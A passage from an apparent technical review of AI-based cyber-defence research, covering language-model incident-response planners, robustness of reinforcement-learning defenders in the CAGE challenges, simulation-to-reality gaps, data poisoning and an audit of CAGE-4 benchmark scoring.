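1. Look up identifiers from the logs, such as the number of a known software flaw, in outside databases and add the results to the prompt.
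2. Ask the model for three candidate actions.
3. For each candidate, let the model predict the next recovery state, propose another action, and continue until it predicts full recovery. Repeat this three times.
4. Choose the candidate with the shortest average recovery.

This is rollout, with the language model as both the base policy and the simulator.

### The limit on hallucination

Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if it leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged. An example is a patch for a flaw that the server does not have. This definition excludes actions that lengthen the recovery. Their next paper, *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, broadens it to include every action that fails to shorten the recovery.

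They prove that the planner avoids a hallucinated action if at least one candidate is sound and

δ > 2η · ‖*J*‖ · (‖*J̃*‖ + 1)

Here δ is the minimum time that a sound action saves, and ‖*J*‖ and ‖*J̃*‖ are the longest true and predicted recovery times. The number η is an upper bound on the total error in the model's predicted probabilities for the next recovery state. The proof also assumes that both recovery times are finite and that there are enough simulated recoveries to give accurate averages.

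The condition is strict. If a sound action saves at least one step and no recovery takes more than six, η must be below 1/84, or about 0.012. If recoveries can take up to 13 steps, η must be below 0.003. Because η covers every state and every action the model could write, one confident wrong prediction breaks the condition.

The other part of the argument concerns the chance that all candidates are bad. If the model hallucinates with probability *h*, and the candidates are independent, that chance is *h*<sup>*N*</sup> for *N* candidates. The true *h* is unknown, but if a fraction *h̄* of *L* test actions are hallucinated, then

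P(*h* ≥ *h̄* + ε) ≤ e<sup>−2ε²*L*</sup>

With the paper's 30 test actions, 99% confidence requires ε = 0.28. If 10% of the test actions were hallucinated, *h* could be as high as 0.38, and three candidates would give a limit of about 5%.

In the experiments, hallucination fell roughly linearly as the number of candidates grew, not exponentially like the limit. Hammar and colleagues suggest that three simulated recoveries were too few to satisfy their assumptions. Shared mistakes may also have contributed, because a model that gets the attack wrong in one candidate is likely to get it wrong in all of them.

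### Results on recorded attacks

The test used 25 incidents from four public datasets, together with five false alarms. The table gives the average recovery time, with an action counted twice if it included unnecessary steps:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned planner | Gemini 2.5 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-Malware-2014 | 14.22 | 19.51 | 18.42 | 14.39 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 12.78 | 13.08 | 12.71 | 13.34 |
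| AIT-IDS-V2-2022 | 14.41 | 15.53 | 19.09 | 19.19 |
| CSLE-IDS-2024 | 12.41 | 16.71 | 18.90 | 21.42 |
| Average | 13.46 | 16.21 | 17.28 | 17.09 |

The planner's average is 17% below that of Gemini 2.5, the best of the large models. The paper's headline figure of "up to 22%" comes from the comparison with o3. The share of failed recoveries is about the same, at 3.0% for the planner and 3.3% for Gemini.

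Most of the planner's advantage comes from one dataset. Compared with the best large model on each dataset, the planner takes 0.2 fewer steps on the first, 0.1 more on the second, 1.1 fewer on the third, and 4.3 fewer on the fourth. The fourth dataset comes from CSLE, the platform on which Hammar and colleagues also staged the attacks for their first training examples.

Even the best planner wasted many steps. In every row of the results, the figure for ineffective actions is about five lower than the recovery time. The paper labels this figure a percentage, but it fits a count much better. If it is a count, recovery needed about five steps and the best planner added more than eight ineffective ones.

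Removing the lookahead raised the planner's recovery time to 20.87, longer than any large model's. Removing fine-tuning raised it to 25.68, and removing the database lookups raised it only to 14.68. The comparison did not include a large model with the same lookahead, so it does not show that a small specialised model is the better choice. In two simulated incidents, including one from CAGE-2, the planner recovered about as quickly as PPO, which needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each incident.

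### Abstaining when the predictions disagree

*Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning* adds a check before the planner acts. If *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the predicted remaining time after candidate *i*, and *T̄* is the average over the *N* candidates, the consistency is

λ = exp[ −(0.9/*N*) · Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*T*<sub>*i*</sub> − *T̄*)² ]

The planner acts only if λ exceeds 0.9. Otherwise it gets feedback from a digital twin or an expert on its preferred action, adds the feedback to the prompt and tries again. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 steps give λ = 0.82, so the planner abstains. With three whole-number predictions, the planner in effect acts only if they all agree.

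The threshold comes from 100 test cases in which the preferred action was hallucinated. It ensures that the planner acts in at most 5% of such cases, provided that new incidents resemble the test cases, but an unfamiliar attack may not resemble them. Agreement also does not prove that a prediction is accurate, since a model can make the same wrong prediction three times.

On the same 25 incidents, the average recovery time fell to 12.02. Without abstention, the probability of hallucination rose from 0.02 to 0.06. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of these requests were unnecessary. In this experiment, the feedback was a written explanation of why the action was effective or not. This helps the planner a great deal, so the gap between it and the large models reflects the extra information as well as better planning.

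### Revising and testing the guess about the attack

The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* revises its guess about the attack when the alerts contradict it. A 14-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 50,000 pairs from the same dataset, predicts the next recovery state and the next alerts. GPT-5.2 chooses each new guess from a list of candidate tactics.

The smaller model predicted the complete recovery state correctly in 98% of held-out examples but was less accurate at predicting alerts. Its F1 score for alerts, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.74 and 0.88 for the four most common attack types but only 0.57 for normal activity, where false alarms follow no clear pattern. A mismatch may therefore come from ordinary traffic rather than a wrong guess.

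The agent recovered up to 23% faster than the large models. Most of this gain came from fine-tuning and lookahead, and revising the guess helped only modestly. This was a weak test of revision because most plans had about five actions. As in the isolation example, recorded logs also don't contain the alerts that would have followed the agent's own responses. Planning five actions took 20 minutes on average.

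A digital twin can supply the missing reactions. Gao and colleagues ask their model ten times which techniques the attacker used and keep those that appear in more than half of the answers. They then try these techniques on the twin to estimate how easily the attack could pass from one server to another. The planner uses the resulting attack graph to decide which server to recover first. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong initial guess makes the whole graph wrong. Their model recognised reconnaissance well, with an F1 score of 0.92, but scored only 0.46 for privilege escalation, the step in which an intruder gains administrator rights.

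*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* replays the whole inferred attack on a digital twin with 33 components. If the replay does not reproduce the observed alerts, affected hosts and backdoors, the model can revise its account once. In one scenario, this raised the share of answers that included a particular privilege escalation from 15% to 65%. Another model then turns each planned action into commands, which the program runs on the twin before accepting them.

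| Scenario | Attack steps identified | Recovered | Best large model | Planning time | Large models' planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% | 90% | 72% | 80 min | 29–34 min |
| Experienced | 76% | 88% | 67% | 103 min | 71–83 min |
| Expert | 100% | 86% | 60% | 107 min | 77–90 min |

The model was compared with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Recovery succeeded most often in the scenario where the model had missed half of the attack steps. This may be a coincidence, since there were only three scenarios, but successful recovery here does not seem to depend much on identifying the attack steps.

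### Where the attack knowledge sits

These planners use a language model instead of a hand-written simulator. The language model replaces the transition function *f* when it predicts the next recovery state, and the observation function *z* when it predicts alerts. Its attack model comes from its original training text and the fine-tuning data, and nobody can read its assumptions directly, as they could with a table of probabilities.

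Only 500 of the 68,000 pairs in the fine-tuning data come from real records. Hammar and colleagues wrote them from attacks they had staged on their testbed, choosing the right answers by hand. Gemini 2.5 and o3 generated the rest, using those 500 as examples. The later planners reuse this dataset. Every attack technique in the test with 33 components, such as Shellshock and SSH password guessing, was also among the attacks staged for the first 500 pairs. The test therefore provides little evidence of performance on unfamiliar attacks.

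Some assumptions about the attacker are written into the prompts. The prompt for the agent that revises its guess includes the rule that a completed part of the recovery can never become incomplete again. Similarly, in the planner with 33 components, a recovered machine always stays safe. Neither system's lookahead can therefore represent an intruder who returns through a second backdoor after eviction. The simulation by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, lets the attack spread to other servers during recovery.

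### How the studies scored recovery

The four public datasets label traffic as harmless or malicious but contain no response plans. Hammar and colleagues wrote the reference plans themselves, following standard procedures. In *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning*, the prompt also gives the model the ideal order of the six stages. A high score therefore shows that a plan resembles a good playbook. This is useful, but weaker than evidence that the plan would have stopped the attack.

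Counting actions also ignores large differences in effort. In the reference plan for a ransomware infection, unplugging the server and blocking its outside contact counts as one action, and so does upgrading every server from Windows XP. The agent that revises its guess is scored in a similar way, with 20 steps assigned to a failed plan, but GPT-5.2 judges each action. GPT-5.2 also revises the agent's guesses, so if it misunderstands an attack, the error could affect both the plan and its score.

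The studies with digital twins measure execution in seconds. Gao and colleagues report 15.1% less recovery time, but that figure excludes planning, model computation and checks on the twin. In the test with 33 components, the novice scenario took 80 minutes to plan and 44 seconds to execute. GPT-5.5 took 29 minutes to plan and 67 seconds to execute, so it finished much sooner when it succeeded, which matters in a ransomware attack.

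In both studies, a recovery counted as successful if it worked on the twin, where the planner had already tested its commands. Gao and colleagues' planner recovered the system in about 90% of runs, while Hammar and colleagues' planner and another earlier system did so in 50–65%. Testing commands in advance probably explains much of this lead, and it would also help a real company if its twin matched the damaged network closely enough.

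## What breaks when the attacker, the network or the alerts change

Every policy is trained or computed for particular conditions, and those conditions change. Attackers acquire new tools, administrators add servers, and software updates alter the alerts. Researchers have tested learned policies under such changes far more often than computed ones, so there is little direct evidence on how well a planner works with an outdated model.

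### An unfamiliar attacker

An early test dates from 2022, when Wolk and colleagues took the defenders they had entered in CAGE-2 and changed one habit of the Meander attacker. Meander does not exploit a host a second time unless its last attempt there failed. The altered version, RandomMeander, picks any host it knows about, including hosts it already controls, so it wastes many of its moves. These are the average rewards in games of 100 steps:

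| Defender | Against Meander | Against RandomMeander |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −972.43 | −794.00 |
| Rule that restores hosts on the latest alert | −192.62 | −175.22 |
| One tuned PPO policy | −22.82 | −37.54 |
| Ensemble of 7 policies | −19.81 | −26.34 |
| Five ensembles, 37 policies in all | −19.45 | −26.83 |

The new attacker is weaker, as the first two rows show, but the three trained defenders lost 33–65% more against it. Wolk and colleagues think this is partly because RandomMeander tries to retake hosts that the defender has cleaned, which never happened in training. Even so, the largest ensemble lost less than a sixth as much as the simple rule.

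In September 2025, King and colleagues slowed both CAGE-2 attackers by making them do nothing in half of their turns. In the worst case, Cardiff's winning defender lost about 21 times as much as usual (a 1,982% increase), because its hand-written rule misclassified the slow Meander as B-line and chose the wrong expert. King and colleagues' own defender, which represents the network as a graph, lost half as much against the slow B-line as against the normal one, and did about as well as before against the slow Meander.

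The evidence suggests that Cardiff's rule explains this better than the graph they credit. The version they tested reads the hosts in a fixed order, so it lacks the main advantage of a graph, and it has no rule for choosing between experts. Wolk and colleagues' tuned PPO policy had neither a graph nor such a rule, and its loss against an unfamiliar attacker grew by 65% rather than twentyfold. King and colleagues' defenders, when trained against only one of the two attackers, did about as well against the other as the weakest of Wolk and colleagues' six entries.

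A threshold policy computed for the earlier two-state example still works well against a slower attacker. In that example, high alert counts occur in 60% of steps during an attack and 10% otherwise, so they occur in 35% of steps if the attacker pauses half the time. The defender then takes 4.5 steps on average to respond instead of 3.1, but the attacker has been active in only about 2.3 of those steps. The policy adds up evidence and does not depend on a particular sequence of moves. It is much less robust to a stealthy attacker who keeps working at full speed, in which case the defender takes 6.8 steps to respond.

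### Attackers that learn or gain new actions

Rice and colleagues wrote a harsher attacker for CAGE-4 that has the same actions as the standard one but gains administrator rights sooner, returns to hosts it already controls and spends more time disrupting services. Against it, the score of KEEP, the CAGE-4 defender from King and colleagues, fell from −187 to −1,116. The other leading defender, H-MARL Expert, fell from −136 to −843. Some of the extra loss is unavoidable because the new attacker does more harm. But by Rice and colleagues' figures, a simple rule that can read the true state of every host would lose only about 275 points, so most of KEEP's loss comes from not knowing where the attacker is or from responding badly. *Trident* had found a roughly sevenfold loss against attackers designed by a language model. Rice and colleagues wrote their attacker by hand, so finding such a weakness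 does not take a sophisticated search.

In October 2026, Potteiger and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, trained attackers against two fixed CAGE-2 defenders. They then gave the attackers two new actions, one that floods a host's services and one that exploits a host more quietly. The percentages are the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server:

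| Attacker's actions | Success against Cardiff | Success against KEEP | KEEP's reward | KEEP's reward after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 66% | 0% | −42.1 | −35.9 |
| With flooding | 61% | 43% | −392.4 | −21.3 |
| With quieter exploits | 72% | 71% | −757.5 | −55.2 |
| With both | 67% | 63% | −894.1 | −39.7 |

The B-line and Meander attackers had a success rate of zero against both Cardiff's defender and KEEP. Cardiff's defender failed once the attacker could learn, even without new actions. KEEP withstood a learning attacker limited to the original actions but failed when the attacker gained new ones.

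Retraining KEEP against the learned attackers cut their success rate to zero, or to 8% when they used quieter exploits. But its losses against B-line and Meander grew by 12–67%, which Potteiger and colleagues call marginal. They tested the retrained defender against the same attackers it had just trained on, so it may have learned to stop those attackers without becoming safer against others. Worst-case training would let the attacker search for a new weakness, retrain the defender against it, and repeat both steps many times.

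A planner whose model lacks the new action is no better off than a trained policy, because the model gives the action's effects a probability of zero. Once somebody adds the action, the planner can use the corrected model in its next decision, while retraining the policy with this study's settings (500 rounds of 25 games) takes 1.25 million simulated steps.

### Why a fixed input vector ties a policy to one network

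A standard CAGE-2 policy receives its 52 bits in the same order each time, four for each host. During training, it may learn that a decoy database works well on the seventh host when certain bits are on. It stores this in the weights attached to those bits and that action. If the seventh and eighth hosts change places in the list, the policy treats each as if it were the other. If the company adds a fourteenth host, the input grows to 56 bits and the number of actions from 145 to 156. The policy has no weights for the new bits and actions, so it cannot run.

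Wolk and colleagues measured the effect on three altered versions of the CAGE-2 network, without retraining. The scores are CAGE-2 totals:

| Network | Five ensembles | One tuned PPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −57.1 | −73.4 |
| Four user machines exchange places | −166.2 | −95.2 |
| Two enterprise servers exchange places | −172.3 | −165.6 |
| Attacker has extra routes to the servers | −71.2 | −74.3 |

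Exchanging hosts roughly tripled the ensembles' losses, even though the network kept the same shape and differed only in its labels. One reason is that a decoy works only on certain operating systems, so decoys that suited one server were useless on the other. The extra routes did less harm. Wolk and colleagues consider adding routes the most realistic of the three changes, since a company usually knows what runs on its machines but not every path between them. The rule that restores hosts based on the latest alert stayed within a few percent of its usual score, a poor −824, on all three networks.

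### What graph inputs change

A graph neural network avoids fixed positions by treating each host as a node and each possible connection as an edge. Every host has a list of features *x*, such as whether it has raised an alert. A layer of the network combines this list with those of the neighbouring hosts:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = σ( *W* · average of *x*<sub>*j*</sub> over host *i* and its neighbours )

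*W* is a table of learned weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Two such layers carry information across two links. Another small network then turns each host's numbers into a score for every action on that host, and the policy converts all the scores into probabilities. The weights are the same for every host, so the order of the hosts does not matter, and a fourteenth host can be added without new weights.

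With two layers, the policy's scores for a host do not reflect an intrusion three links away. King and colleagues therefore built another version that adds a summary of the whole network to each host's numbers. They trained every version on a single random network in Yawning Titan and tested it on 50 new networks of the same size. A score of 1 means that no host was ever compromised:

| Input | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
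|---|---|---|---|
| Standard vector | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Graph, hosts in fixed order | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Graph, hosts in any order | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| The same with a network summary | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The second row shows that a policy with graph inputs still fails on new networks if a later layer reads the hosts in a fixed order. The other two versions did very well on 40 hosts, perhaps because a larger network gives more varied experience. The uneven results on smaller networks may be partly due to chance, since each policy trained on only one network.

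In CAGE-2, shuffling all the hosts changed the scores of the two any-order versions by less than 2%. The fixed-order version dropped to −1,951, about the same as choosing actions at random. Adding or removing one host made little difference, but both any-order versions struggled when eight user machines joined the network. On the unchanged network, the any-order versions did only slightly worse, scoring −60 and −62, compared with −57 for the fixed-order version and −55 for Cardiff.

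A planner can also handle a new network if somebody updates its map. C-POMCP's test on random layouts could show nothing beyond that. If the planner's attack graph lacks a new link, it rules out any intrusion that arrives through that link. Keeping the map correct is also hard in practice. Wolk and colleagues point out that even sophisticated organisations struggle to keep track of their machines.

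### From the simulator to real software

In *CybORG* (2021), which introduced the simulator behind the CAGE challenges, Standen, Lucas and colleagues trained 21 attacker policies to take over a Windows server in a network of three hosts. All 21 succeeded in the simulator. Each then made ten attempts on virtual machines, using real attack tools, and 139 of the 210 attempts (66%) succeeded. Researchers often quote this figure as the success rate for policies that move from simulation to emulation. *FOE-Dreamer* cites it as evidence of the gap that simulator-trained defenders face, although it measures the success of attackers.

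Almost half of the 21 policies succeeded every time, but four never did. Without those four, the average success rate is 82%. One policy failed because it skipped a step needed to get past the firewall. It had probably learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's observations that was missing in the emulator. Some other failures may have occurred only because exploits don't always work. All 21 policies had met the same standard in the simulator, so only a test on real software could show which four would fail.

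Results from other attacker studies vary just as much. In *NASimEmu* (2023), an attacker trained in simulation reached sensitive data on an emulated network of ten hosts with only small discrepancies, but this was a single run of 17 steps. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) moved an attacker from one simulator to another, and the attacker's win rate fell from 99.1% to 47.4%. The second simulator's task is also harder, so the mismatch between simulators does not account for the whole drop.

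The evidence is thinner for defenders. The KTH policies lost little reward on the digital twin, but their simulator was fitted to data from that twin. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence programme that moved a defender from a simulator to a real system with some success, after a significant engineering effort.

Simulators leave out many complications of real networks. *FOE-Dreamer* lists authentication delays, actions that fail halfway, services that depend on each other and user traffic patterns. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) adds that the CAGE-2 simulator lacks actions that human defenders have. One remedy is to generate the simulator from recordings of an emulated network, so that the policy trains with the actions it will later use, but this can require a lot of data. The first version of the system in *Unified Emulation-Simulation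 Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) needed as many recordings as it would take to train one agent directly in the emulator.

In April 2026, Hicks and colleagues divided the problem into two gaps. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated hosts, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap arises when a designer turns a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Even a perfect copy of the network would leave the modelling gap open. For example, if blocking an address takes a second and rebuilding a server takes ten minutes, a policy that trained with both as single steps will underestimate what the attacker can do during a rebuild. Their main recommendations are to:

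- start with a small version of the problem, and check the simulator against emulated or real software
- train against attackers that act randomly, switch policies or learn, alongside realistic users
- build observations from what monitoring tools actually report
- give actions realistic durations, and let both sides act at the same time
- describe hosts separately, for instance in a graph, if the network may change
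- repeat training with several random seeds, and measure what happens to the hosts as well as the reward

This advice draws on the experience of workshop participants, and nobody has yet measured how much each item improves the transfer to real software.

A model used to compute a policy must also specify what the defender sees and how long actions take, so the policy is exposed to both gaps. Before deployment, the designer can compare measured alert counts with those predicted by the model or by a training simulator. If they differ, a threshold policy may need only a new alert distribution for its belief update, while a neural network usually needs another round of training.

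### Manipulated alerts and training data

An attacker can also contaminate the data a defender learns from, or influence what the defender sees during an attack. Many studies don't address these threats. *FOE-Dreamer*, for instance, excludes poisoned training and attacks on its world model. Hicks and colleagues report that FARLAND, an older training environment, does include attackers that manipulate the defender's observations.

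Potteiger and colleagues' quieter exploit lowers the chance of detection from 95% to 10%, which raises the probability that two exploits in a row go unnoticed from 0.25% to 81%. An attacker trained to use this exploit multiplied KEEP's loss by 18. When King and colleagues shuffled the hosts, a policy that depends on the order of its inputs did no better than chance. The shuffling was not an attack, but corrupted inputs could have a similar effect on such a policy.

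Contaminated data also harms a computed policy. In the two-state example, suppose the contamination triples the estimated rate of high alert counts in normal operation, from 10% to 30%. The first high count then raises the belief in an attack to 0.18 instead of 0.40, and the defender acts on the third high count instead of the second. An analyst who reviews the model might notice the tripled rate, but in a neural network the same bias would be spread over thousands of weights. Worst-case training can prepare either kind of defender only for the forms of manipulation that the simulator includes.

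### What a CAGE-4 score measures

The CAGE-4 benchmark uses a new network in every game, so it seems well suited to testing how defenders cope with change. However, Rice and colleagues audited it in November 2026 and found that its scores are harder to interpret than they appear.

The score adds up penalties for work that simulated users lose, services they cannot reach and disruptions by the attacker. It also includes a one-point penalty for every restore command, which the reward tables in the challenge's documentation omit. KEEP sends about 77 restore commands per game, so this penalty makes up 41% of its loss. H-MARL Expert sends 37, and the penalty makes up 27% of its loss. The penalty accounts for 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders. Some penalty for restoring is reasonable because it interrupts users, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much damage the attacker did.

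Chance also has a large effect on scores. A PPO policy draws its actions at random from its probabilities, and the official evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network but not for these draws. The draws account for 89% of the variation between KEEP's games. An average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two evaluations of the same policy differed by as much as 15. The top two entries on the leaderboard are less than 5 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the difference has a standard error of about 9, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. Always taking the most probable action, instead of drawing at random, lowered KEEP's score from −187 to −552.

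Some papers also report what share of a defender's restore commands was justified. For KEEP, the share is 46% if a restore counts as justified only when the host was actually compromised just before the restore finished, but 72% if any unresolved alert on the host is enough.

### The published comparisons

KEEP and H-MARL Expert became the reference defenders because their developers released the code and trained weights. KEEP finished fifth of 14 in the contest, and none of the four teams ahead of it released theirs. A new method that beats KEEP may therefore still be worse than the best known defender.

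Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of results, the leaderboard and four papers from 2026. To compare two scores, a reader has to know which exact version of each defender played, how its games were sampled, what the score counted and which attacker it faced. None of the five supplies all of this:

| Source | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Leaderboard | One average per entry, with no random seeds; the top four defenders are unavailable |
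| *Trident* | Retrained KEEP and said so, but did not identify the resulting weights |
| ACDZero | Took KEEP's score from the leaderboard, with a spread about a third of what the audit measured |
| HC-MARL, a hierarchical defender | Used seven defenders where the benchmark has five |
| An evaluation of language-model attackers | Gave no spread, and did not identify the version of H-MARL |

HC-MARL compares its scores of −131.6 and −146.2 with −181.62 for a weaker version of H-MARL, although H-MARL's Expert version had scored −129.53, better than either. HC-MARL also reports at least 227 restore commands per game. At a penalty of one point each, these alone would exceed its reported loss, so either the scores omit the penalty or the scores and command counts come from different games.

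The evidence that harsher attackers defeat these defenders is much stronger than the evidence from these comparisons between defenders. A sixfold loss is far larger than the noise, and the restore penalty makes up only 7% of KEEP's loss against Rice and colleagues' attacker.

The audit does not cover CAGE-2. Actions there finish within one step, so a defender is never still busy when the next command arrives, which is when the CAGE-4 simulator drops commands. The CAGE-2 leaderboard also reported 1,000 games per condition, with confidence intervals and the random seed. But those intervals do not include differences between training runs, and Cardiff's score of −54.57, which later work usually uses for comparison, comes from one trained defender.
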